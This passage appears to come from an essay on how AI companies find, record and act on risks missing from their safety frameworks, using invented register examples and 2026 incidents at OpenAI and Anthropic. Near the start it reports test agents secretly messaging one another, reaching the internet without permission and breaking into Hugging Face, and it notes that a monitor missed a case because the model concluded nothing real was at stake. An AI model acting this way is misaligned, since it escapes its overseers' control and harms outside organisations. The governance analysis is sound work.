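OpenAI also had a near miss on 4 July, when its agents' activity overloaded and disabled an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a known weakness, later rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems within a week. The team had repaired the damage without discovering that the models had been communicating and reaching the internet for weeks.

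Both companies also misclassified their incidents at first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company initially saw the attack mainly as a security issue. Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures, partly because it believed what the models had written about being in a simulation. Both companies later concluded that their models had been misaligned. The classification affects the response because a security team will fix the network, while a team that studies misalignment will look for other situations where the model might behave the same way. After any serious incident, a company could ask both teams for an explanation before settling on one.

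Public databases of AI incidents let a company learn from other people's mistakes, but they can't include harms that haven't happened yet, and many rely on voluntary reports. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the recorded cases may be the ones that attracted the most attention, rather than the most likely or most severe.

### Ask staff and outside experts

In late May, about six weeks before the models reached Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and getting internet access it should not have had. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already listed employee reports as one way to detect incidents, so a reporting channel existed, at least formally.

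UBS had a similar failure, with auditors and analysts each knowing part of what was wrong. People may not realise that what they have seen is important, so a general invitation to report concerns isn't enough. It is better to ask specific questions, such as "What has a model done this month that surprised you?" It also helps to ask people separately before bringing them together, so that junior staff don't just agree with their managers. Then one person has to read all the answers and look for connections.

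OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff should raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a test. The rules seem well designed to address what went wrong in May, but they are too new to have much of a track record.

Outsiders are less likely to share the company's assumptions, but they can find only what the company lets them see. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI and covered events from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, starting on 7 July. In both accounts, the warning in late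 May was outside the investigation's scope.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information. METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A company that wants outsiders to find omitted risks should let them choose at least some of what they examine.

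### Can anyone search for an unknown risk?

An obvious objection to searching for omitted risks is that nobody can look for something they haven't thought of. On this view, a search for truly unknown risks is only for show, and the company would do better to spend the money on risks it understands.

The objection is correct about some risks, since no workshop in 1920 would have listed a flaw in a web browser. But someone else often knows about a risk that a company's leaders don't, as with the May warning at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that the details of the attack would have been hard to predict, but that expert assessments and cyber tests had already suggested that models could do something like it. The missing step was to connect this ability with the way OpenAI ran its tests.

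An engineer can also search for a risk without first describing it, for example by asking what happens if a model reaches "more" machines than intended.

Safeguards that work without anyone naming the risk are well worth having, but they can miss the same risks as the people and models that build them. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face, but it had improved that monitoring using hindsight from this incident. When Anthropic tried a new monitor on the first three cases it had found, the monitor missed the worst one because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

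It is harder to know when to stop searching. Ecologists have a method for counting fish that gives a rough guide. Two teams search separately and then compare their lists. If the first team finds n₁ risks, the second finds n₂, and m risks are on both lists, then

estimated total ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one team finds 20 risks and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. Together they have found 25 different risks, and the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30, so about five are still missing.

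This works only if the teams search independently and all the risks are about equally easy to find. Two teams of biologists from the same company might find 14 of the same risks. The estimate would then be about 21, the number they had already found, and they would wrongly conclude that their list was complete. The second team should therefore be as different from the first as possible. Even then, the estimate is better evidence that risks are missing than that the list is complete.

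### What became of OpenAI's search

OpenAI made seeking out "unknown-unknowns" one of the five main elements of its 2023 framework. It gave this job to its Preparedness team, which was to follow new research, watch for misuse and propose new categories of risk. The team had to report monthly to the internal advisory group, the company's leadership and the board, although any of them could change the schedule. To add a category, the team would draft new wording for the framework and set out the evidence for and against it. The leadership would decide, and the board could overrule it. The framework also included a faster process for urgent risks.

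This design was better than any in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues later scored, because it gave a named team a regular duty to look for omitted risks and a way to get the framework changed. It still depended on the company's leaders accepting the team's findings.

By April 2025, OpenAI was choosing its categories through a "holistic risk assessment" that drew on its own research and outside advice, and reviewing them periodically or when it learned something significant. It also introduced five Research Categories, three of which came from dividing up older categories. The other two, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, were new as separate categories, so the search for omitted risks may have identified them. But a promise to review the list periodically is weaker than a promise to search continuously for missing risks.

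*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

In August, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company now acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. These safeguards address the omission that the Hugging Face attack exposed. A reviewer could check whether anyone is still looking for other omitted risks by asking OpenAI when its board last received a report on unknown risks, and which candidates the company considered and rejected.

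## How to record omitted risks and estimate their size

When a company finds an omitted risk, someone should add it to a register, which is a maintained list of omitted risks. The entry should be detailed enough that other people can check its reasoning and notice when it goes out of date. Most of an entry is easy to fill in, but the size of the risk is hard to estimate, and experts' estimates of the same AI risk can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Rough estimates are still useful because they can show that the omitted risks may together be larger than a risk the company already tracks.

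### What an entry contains

Ziosi and colleagues note that, under most risk management standards, organisations should record and report on their risks. A register of omitted risks also has to include the reason each risk has no threshold or required test. The closest existing example is the inventory of model limitations that British banks must keep from 2028. Six of the nine fields below adapt that inventory or the rules around it, and the other three are proposals for AI companies.

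| Field | What to write | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Who or what causes the harm, how, and to whom | Adapted: banks describe each limitation and assumption |
| Kind of omission | Excluded, unmeasured, or unrecognised until a given date | Proposal |
| Reason | Why the framework has no threshold for the risk, and who decided this | Proposal |
| Affected threat models | Which tracked risks the omission could make worse or harder to judge | Adapted: banks record what could affect their models' results |
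| Size range | Low and high estimates of probability and harm, or a scenario | Adapted: banks measure each material missing risk, though not as a range |
| Evidence | The data and assumptions behind the estimate, with a level of confidence | Adapted: banks list proxy data and numbers that experts chose |
| Owner | One named person | Adapted: a senior manager answers for the bank's models |
| Warning sign | An event that should prompt an immediate update | Proposal |
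| Review date | The latest date for the next update | Adapted: banks update their analysis at least quarterly |

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects one senior manager, or at most two, to confirm in writing each year that a bank's market-risk models comply with its rules. If they can't, the bank must present a credible plan to fix the problem or show that it is immaterial. An AI company's omitted risks are much more varied than a bank's, so each entry needs its own owner, preferably someone with the authority to act on it.

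The evidence field should list assumptions as well as data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, suggests tracking the assumptions behind each number in a risk estimate, with the evidence for them and a level of confidence. The company can then see which estimates are undermined by new information. For example, an estimate for manipulation might assume that most people ignore political messages from strangers. If a good study found otherwise, the company would have reason to revise the estimate the same week.

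The workshop participants generally agreed that new evidence should prompt updates, and that a fixed calendar alone isn't enough. They thought a much more capable model or a new kind of attack would be a good reason to update. In the register, the warning sign prompts these updates, and the review date is a backup in case nobody notices the sign.

### Three completed entries

These entries belong to an invented company that tracks cyberattacks but omits three other risks. All the estimates are invented too.

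| Field | Manipulation | Harm from the company's own testing | Fault shared by many deployed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | A government uses the model to talk privately with millions of voters and changes an election result | A model under test gets onto the internet and damages other organisations' systems | Thousands of firms use agents built on one model, and the same error makes them all corrupt their records in the same week |
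| Kind of omission | Excluded | Unrecognised until July 2026, now unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Reason | The leadership decided in 2025 that the harm was not severe enough | The company's threat models began at release, so nobody examined the tests | The company tests only a few copies at a time |
| Affected threat models | None | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, because an attacker could exploit the same fault everywhere |
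| Size range | 0.5% to 5% a year, $20 billion, plus damage to democracy | 10% to 30% a year, $1 billion | 0.1% to 2% a year, $200 billion |
| Evidence | Small persuasion experiments; low confidence that they predict votes | Break-ins by several developers' models in 2026; high confidence that it can happen, low confidence about the cost | Ordinary software faults that hit many firms at once; no AI example; low confidence |
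| Owner | Head of misuse investigations | Head of research security | Head of customer deployment |
| Warning sign | Investigators find a campaign with more than 10,000 fake accounts | A model under test reaches any outside address | Ten customers report the same unusual error within a day |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 | 15 January 2027 | 1 March 2027 |

The entry for the shared fault shows why entries should list the affected threat models. If an attacker could use one fault against every customer, the company's estimate for cyberattacks may also be too low, and someone reading only the cyber assessment would have no reason to suspect this.

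A warning sign should be something a particular person would see. "Growing public concern about elections" would be a poor sign for the first entry, because nobody could say when it had happened. The number of fake accounts is arbitrary, but investigators can count them.

### What the three risks add up to

The company estimates that its tracked cyber risk has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm from this risk is therefore 0.02 × $50 billion, or $1 billion a year. The same multiplication gives a low and a high figure for the expected annual harm from each omitted risk.

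| Risk | Probability each year | Harm if it happens | Expected harm, low | Expected harm, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (tracked) | 2% | $50 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Manipulation | 0.5% to 5% | $20 billion | $0.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Harm from testing | 10% to 30% | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Shared fault | 0.1% to 2% | $200 billion | $0.2 billion | $4.0 billion |
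| The three omitted risks together | | | $0.4 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Their share of the total | | | 29% | 84% |

If the company published only its tracked risk, it would report $1.0 billion, although its own estimates imply a total of $1.4 billion to $6.3 billion. Even using the low estimates, more than a quarter of the expected harm is outside the framework. A real company would also have ranges for the tracked risk and the size of each harm, which would widen the range for the total.

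The register shows where research would help most. The total for the omitted risks could vary by $4.9 billion, and the shared fault accounts for $3.8 billion of that. Murray and colleagues recommend using risk models to direct research at whichever number contributes most to the uncertainty. Here that would mean studying how often many copies of a model make the same mistake at once, even if the company finds manipulation more interesting or more embarrassing.

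Three entries are unlikely to be a complete list. Jackson and colleagues warn that many risk estimates are in effect lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound can help a company compare precautions, but it can't show that a model is safe enough to release.

### Low, middle or high estimates

The company also needs a materiality line, above which an omitted risk is large enough to affect a decision. It might set the line at $0.5 billion a year, half the expected harm of the risk it already tracks. None of the three omitted risks would exceed that on the low estimates, but manipulation and the shared fault would on the high estimates.

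The middle of the range can be calculated in more than one way, and the choice affects whether manipulation falls above or below the line. Halfway between 0.5% and 5% is 2.75%, which gives manipulation an expected harm of $0.55 billion, just above the line. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates' product, is about 1.6%, which gives $0.32 billion, below the line. If the company thinks the two ends of the range are equally likely, it should use 2.75%, because expected harm depends on the ordinary average. Whichever it uses, it should record the choice in the register.

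Jackson and colleagues suggest that the choice of estimate should depend on the decision it will inform. Someone setting or enforcing a limit on risk may need high estimates, while low or approximate ones may be enough for deciding which precautions to take first. The consequences of being wrong support this. A company that wrongly treats a small risk as material spends some time on an unnecessary study, but one that wrongly dismisses the shared fault could be ignoring $4 billion of expected harm a year.

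But a company that always used high estimates would spend most of its budget on the risks it understood least, because the top of a risk's range tends to be higher when less is known about it. I would use the high estimate to decide whether a risk deserves a closer look, and an average to divide the budget among the risks that do.

### Materiality in practice

A line based only on expected harm can miss very large, unlikely disasters. A 1 in 10,000 chance of $2 trillion in harm is an expected harm of $0.2 billion, well below the line. The company could add a second rule that any risk that could credibly cause more than $100 billion in harm is material, whatever its probability. The shared fault would then qualify even on the low estimate.

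Small risks also need to be assessed together. The PRA expects a bank to record each missing risk's size relative to the total for all of them, and to recalculate at least 90% of that total every month. On the high estimates in the example, the shared fault makes up 75% of the total, manipulation 19% and testing 6%. The first two make up 94% together, so the company could update them more often than testing.

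Falling below the materiality line wouldn't be a reason to ignore the testing risk. If an independent check of each test's network connection cost $1 million a year and halved the chance of harm, it would prevent between $50 million and $150 million of expected harm a year, or 50 to 150 times its cost. Materiality is a good guide to how much to study a risk, but a cheap precaution may be worth taking without any study.

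### When nobody can defend a probability

For some risks, the company will have no evidence to support even a wide range of probabilities. It can then estimate the loss in one severe but credible scenario, as British banks do when they lack suitable data. For gradual loss of human influence, the scenario might be a national tax authority that can't work for three months after its AI supplier fails. If the authority normally collects $10 billion a month, the failure would delay $30 billion of revenue. The final loss would probably be smaller, but the company can use this figure as a starting point without guessing how likely the failure is.

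The company can also work backwards from its materiality line:

probability at which a risk becomes material = materiality line ÷ harm

For the shared fault, this is $0.5 billion ÷ $200 billion, or 0.25% a year. Experts who can't choose between 0.1% and 2% may still agree on whether the chance is above 0.25%. If they don't, it seems sensible to treat the risk as material until they do. The same calculation gives 2.5% for manipulation and 50% for testing.

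### Why expected harms add up and extreme losses don't

Expected harms can be added even when the risks are correlated. Suppose the tracked cyber risk and the shared fault, at its high estimate, each have a 2% chance of happening in a given year. Their combined expected harm is the same whether they are unrelated or a single fault always causes both.

| | Unrelated | Always together |
|---|---|---|
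| Expected harm | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Chance of any loss in a year | 3.96% | 2% |
| Chance of losing $250 billion in a year | 0.04% | 2% |

If the risks always occur together, bad years are rarer but much worse, so the average loss stays the same. The difference matters to an insurer or a government that has to survive the worst year. A loss of $250 billion is 50 times more likely when the risks occur together, but the $5.0 billion total doesn't show this.

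Adding extreme losses can also give a total that is too low. Suppose two unrelated risks each have a 0.8% chance a year of causing $20 billion of harm. Each causes a loss in fewer than one year in a hundred, so its 99% yearly VaR is zero, and the two VaRs add up to zero. But the chance that at least one of them happens is about 1.6%, so the VaR of the pair is $20 billion. Adding gave too high a total in the earlier example of a bank with a missing exchange rate, but a company can't assume that the sum will always be a cautious estimate.

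The rule for expected harms has one important exception. If one event makes another more damaging, the total must also include the extra harm. For instance, a shared fault might disable the systems that firms would use to stop a cyberattack. If the fault and the attack always happened together, and the combination added $100 billion in harm, the company would need to add 2% × $100 billion, or $2 billion, to its total. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of AI agents, described earlier, involved causes of this kind.

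Expert surveys are easy to misread for similar reasons. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took extra precautions. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

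### Harms without a fair price

The $20 billion in the manipulation entry might cover strikes, lost investment and the cost of a new election, but not the harm of living under a government that people didn't choose. Pricing that harm would make the arithmetic easier, but the result would depend almost entirely on who chose the price.

Saeri and colleagues described five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of ten kinds of harm, rather than putting a single price on them all. The harms include deaths and injuries, financial loss, and damage to privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. A catastrophic harm could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

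This still involves an exchange rate between different kinds of harm. If a million deaths and $100 billion are equally severe, each death counts as $100,000, which many people would find far too low. The researchers accept that the levels may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their scale also has a gap between "severe" losses of up to $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones of more than $100 billion, so the $50 billion cyberattack in the example fits neither level.

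A register can use such a scale without treating the levels as equal. The company would size each risk by up to three measures (money, deaths, and a described level for anything else) and set a separate materiality threshold for each measure. A risk that crossed any threshold would be material. Manipulation could then be material for its damage to democracy alone. The company's leaders would still have to decide how much to spend on election risks and how much on ransomware, but they would have to give their reasons openly.

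### How reliable are expert estimates?

Most entries will depend on expert judgement, and the evidence about its quality is mixed. Experts have overestimated how much AI helps people in practice and underestimated how fast AI improves.

One of the best tests of forecasts of AI risk comes from a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from mid-2025. Before anyone knew the results, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 27% of those with AI would complete all three tasks, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

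Virologists made the worst predictions, with a median of 40% for the AI group. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, did best with 16%. There were only 17 virologists, so this difference could be partly due to chance. We can also infer little from the trial about the much stronger models of late 2026.

The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, those two probabilities imply 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. The estimates moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's predictions, which is encouraging, although agreement doesn't prove that the new range is right.

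Predictions of AI progress have tended to err in the opposite direction. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what later happened, and specialists gave 24.6%. The specialists did better this time, so neither group is reliably more accurate.

In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was also unrelated to how high or low they estimated long-term risks to be. A company therefore can't easily use track records to decide whose estimate of a catastrophe to believe. It can improve its estimates by combining several people's forecasts, since the tournament's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

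Estimates also go out of date quickly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several specified abilities. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the research, the experts didn't expect those abilities before 2030, but models already had some of them. A register that listed only the 0.3% might have been out of date from the start. The experts also thought safeguards could bring the risk back down to nearly 0.3%, so a register entry should record which safeguards it assumes.

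A more recent example comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which describes a spring 2026 survey about how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Cyber estimates seem especially likely to go out of date, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters were fairly close on most tests but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench.

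Experts also make ordinary mistakes. In the ransomware study described earlier, one expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had ignored it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also reports that the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Whoever keeps the register should therefore take particular care to ask for the reasoning behind dollar figures, and should check for answers that make no sense before averaging them.

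AI models can produce estimates more cheaply, but Jackson and colleagues point out that using them is circular, because the model may be assessing systems much like itself. I would use a model to look for gaps in an expert's reasoning, but would not record its estimate as the only one in an entry.

Saeri and colleagues' results also need care. Their experts rated only risks in their own fields, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than most. The researchers describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, not measured frequencies. They report a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, with a range of 16.9% to 26.4%. That range reflects uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual experts disagreed far more, especially about the worst outcomes, so a company shouldn't use the range as the low and high estimates in its register. It would also have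 to convert the probability to the time period its register uses, because a 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year.

### How registers fail

An entry such as "AI may have negative effects on society" is true but too vague to be of much use, because nobody could estimate the risk's size, choose a warning sign for it, or tell whether it had happened. A good test is whether two people who read the description would agree a year later that the event had or hadn't happened.

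A company's lawyers may prefer a vague entry, because a precise one could help someone suing the company to show that it knew about a danger and did nothing. Without legal protection, the company has a reason to write as little as possible. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested "safe harbour" rules, which would give some legal protection to organisations that disclose a risk early. They also supported sharing general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted bodies.

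Other entries are too exact. Multiplying the geometric mean of the shared fault's probabilities by $200 billion gives $894 million, but the estimate could be anywhere from $200 million to $4 billion. Breaking a risk into more detailed steps can make this worse. Jackson and colleagues warn that detail gives a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. One significant figure and a range are usually enough.

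Coloured grids of likelihood and severity have the opposite fault. If one square covers probabilities from 1% to 10% and harms from $1 billion to $10 billion, expected harm within it runs from $10 million to $1 billion, so risks on both sides of the materiality line would have the same colour. Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, considers such grids ineffective and blames poorly trained risk managers for turning AI risk management into a "checklist placebo". That is one academic's strong opinion, and a grid can still be a helpful summary if the register records the numbers behind it.

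Splitting a risk is harder to spot. The head of customer deployment might replace the shared fault with ten entries, one for each industry. At the high estimate, each would have a 2% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, or $0.4 billion in expected harm, so all ten would fall below the $0.5 billion line. The split may be honest, since hospitals and banks need different safeguards. The company can keep the ten entries, but it should add up the expected harm from those with a common cause before comparing the total with the line.

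The easiest mistake is to treat a risk as under control because it is on the list. The testing entry could have an owner, good evidence and a new review date every quarter while the company kept running its tests exactly as before. If its yearly chance stayed at 10% to 30%, the harm would have a 27% to 66% chance of happening within three years. A reader can check for this mistake by asking the owner what the company has done differently since the entry was written.

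## How to review omitted risks and act on them

Entries in a risk register go out of date, and nobody has to act on them unless the company has a routine for doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI both review their risks and have recently given outsiders a larger part in these reviews. But in their published terms, neither company specifically asks those outsiders whether its list of tracked risks is complete. When a risk looks large and nobody can measure it, a company can still limit how many people use a model and for what. These limits are the closest equivalent AI companies have to the capital banks hold against losses.

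### A review cycle

A company could use a cycle like this one:

1. The owner of each entry updates it every quarter. If the owner misses the date, the company treats the risk as material until someone has reviewed it.
2. Some events force a review within a week. These include the entry's warning sign, a serious incident at any AI developer, a much more capable model, and a change to any other policy that the company relies on to cover the risk.
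3. One named person decides whether to move a risk onto or off the tracked list. This person shouldn't run a product or earn a bonus for releasing one.
4. The same person writes down the reason for each decision and what evidence would reverse it.
5. A committee of the board can overrule the decision in either direction, and has to give its own reasons in writing.

Without the rule about missed dates, an overdue entry would normally stay as it was, so a company that neglected its register would keep all its old exclusions. OpenAI has a similar rule for monitoring its models. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

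Changes to other policies can weaken the case for omitting a risk, but they are easy to overlook. For example, OpenAI's case for leaving out persuasion would weaken if the company relaxed its ban on political campaigning, even if its models were no more persuasive than before.

The company also needs rules for adding risks to the tracked list and removing them. It could add a risk when the high estimate of expected harm exceeds its materiality line and it has a test good enough to support a threshold. Removing a risk should be harder, for example by requiring the high estimate to stay below half the line for two reviews in a row. If the company used a single $0.5 billion line for both decisions, a risk with quarterly estimates of $0.45 billion, $0.55 billion, $0.48 billion and $0.52 billion would cross it three times in a year, although little had changed.

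### One risk through the cycle

One example is the shared fault from the previous section, where thousands of firms use agents built on one model and the same error could make all the agents corrupt the firms' records in the same week. The invented company estimated the probability at 0.1% to 2% a year and the harm at $200 billion. The table leaves out reviews that changed nothing.

| Date | New evidence | Expected harm per year | Decision |
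|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 (scheduled) | None, and no test exists | $0.2 billion to $4 billion | Treat as material but unmeasured. Give each new version to a tenth of customers for the first week. Pay for a test by September |
| 20 April 2027 (early) | Eleven customers report the same unusual error in one day | $1 billion to $4 billion | Keep the limit and extend it to two weeks |
| 1 September 2027 (scheduled) | The test is ready | $1 billion to $4 billion | Move the risk onto the tracked list and set a threshold |
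| 1 June 2028 (scheduled) | For two reviews running, customers' separate backups have cut the likely harm to $20 billion and the probability to between 0.2% and 1% | $0.04 billion to $0.2 billion | The risk officer removes the risk, and the board committee overrules her |

For the test, engineers give 200 copies of the agent the same bookkeeping tasks, with different customers' data, and count the tasks on which most copies make the same mistake. The company sets its threshold at one such task in 1,000. If the true rate is p and the engineers try n tasks, the chance of seeing no shared mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so the engineers need roughly 3,000 tasks without a shared mistake to be fairly confident that the rate is below the threshold. Even then, the result is a proxy, because it doesn't show how often a shared mistake would become a disaster, and it is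 little use if the tasks don't resemble customers' real work.

The risk officer had followed the rule for removing a risk. But customers kept separate backups only because the company's contracts required them. The company had added that requirement when it began tracking the risk. If the risk came off the list, a sales manager could drop the requirement to win a customer, and the harm could return to $200 billion. The committee therefore kept the risk on the list. Before removing a risk, a company should check whether the risk would still be small without the safeguards added because of tracking.

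### What Anthropic commits to

Anthropic has the most detailed published procedure. Besides its regular Risk Reports, it promises an early analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It also promises to publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

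Both triggers concern a new model. An incident, or a new threat from an old model, wouldn't require Anthropic to publish anything before the next regular report, which could be almost six months away. Anthropic disclosed its own testing incidents sooner, but this part of its policy didn't require it to.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report afterwards, along with staff criticism. The board, in consultation with the Trust, must approve any change to the policy. Dropping one of the four threat models on the policy's minimum list would therefore need the board's approval, but the two executives can decide to omit a threat model that isn't on the list.

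The policy has strong rules for a report's outside reviewers. They need experience in testing for dangerous abilities, including how such tests can mislead. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They see a nearly complete report and can publish their concerns, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

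The topics reviewers must cover are narrower. Anthropic lists four main ones: whether the report has enough information to assess the "identified risks", how good its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees with its key claims, and how to reduce the identified risks further. A reviewer could raise a missing risk when assessing the reasoning, since each report has to state how Anthropic chose its threat models. But a reviewer could also cover all four topics without considering whether any risks are missing. Anthropic could fix this by also asking reviewers which severe risks the report leaves out and whether the reasons are good enough.

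Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits important information. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of a whole report or of particular sections, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewer. The Trust could therefore request a review of just the section on choosing threat models.

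Timing also limits what a reviewer can achieve. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments could therefore arrive 37 days after the board receives the report, when executives have already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board's review.

A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but explicitly doesn't judge the results. Anthropic reviewed itself in a similar way in 2024 and admitted several shortfalls. For instance, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests didn't use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The self-review was useful and fairly candid, but it only listed problems with how Anthropic had tested for risks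 already in its policy. Neither kind of review will reveal which risks the policy omits, because both only check whether Anthropic followed it.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's framework describes a similar internal review, in which the company's leadership makes the final decisions and a board committee oversees them. It doesn't specify how often OpenAI must review its list of risks.

In August 2026, events forced an early review of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework to combine its safeguards for training and release, and to better reflect what future models can do and where they run. It still used the old framework to classify Astra on 1 September, and does not appear to have published a revised one by early December.

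OpenAI was right to strengthen its safeguards before rewriting the document, since a new document wouldn't have contained Astra. But during a long gap, outsiders don't know which new practices are commitments and which OpenAI could quietly drop. The revision's stated aims also concern how OpenAI handles dangerous models in general, and don't include reviewing which risks belong on the list or returning to the continuous search for unknown risks that OpenAI promised in 2023.

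OpenAI meanwhile announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

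| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that existing tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
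| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, without pay |

All four projects concern misaligned models and the safeguards against them, which is understandable after the attack on Hugging Face. METR has the best chance of finding something new, because it can look for failures that nobody has tested for. But none of the four covers risks such as concentration of power or harm to users' mental health.

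The terms also limit what the assessors can learn and publish. For Transluce's assessment, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the board's committee will get the full findings. Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In return, both organisations can tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions, so readers can see where the gaps are.

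In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several researchers think the programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

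These limits are a bigger problem for finding omitted risks than for checking known ones. An assessor who wants to know whether a test detects deception can ask for the test and its results, but nobody can ask for documents about a problem they have never heard of. An outsider would most likely have learned of the May 2026 warning inside OpenAI through a casual conversation or the company chat. Wide access increases the risk of leaks, so a company might reasonably begin with a few trusted people, but it could still let them talk to anyone at the company.

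### What to do about a large risk that nobody can measure

AI companies have no single equivalent of the capital that British banks hold against missing risks, but they have several partial ones.

A company can leave a wider safety margin by acting before the evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security around Astra because it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability. The capability was confirmed 25 days later, and without the margin Astra would have had weaker protection until then. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but found it increasingly hard to be sure. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Margins waste time and money when the alarm is false. They also require something to measure, so they help little with a risk like gradual loss of human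 influence, where nobody knows what score would be too close.

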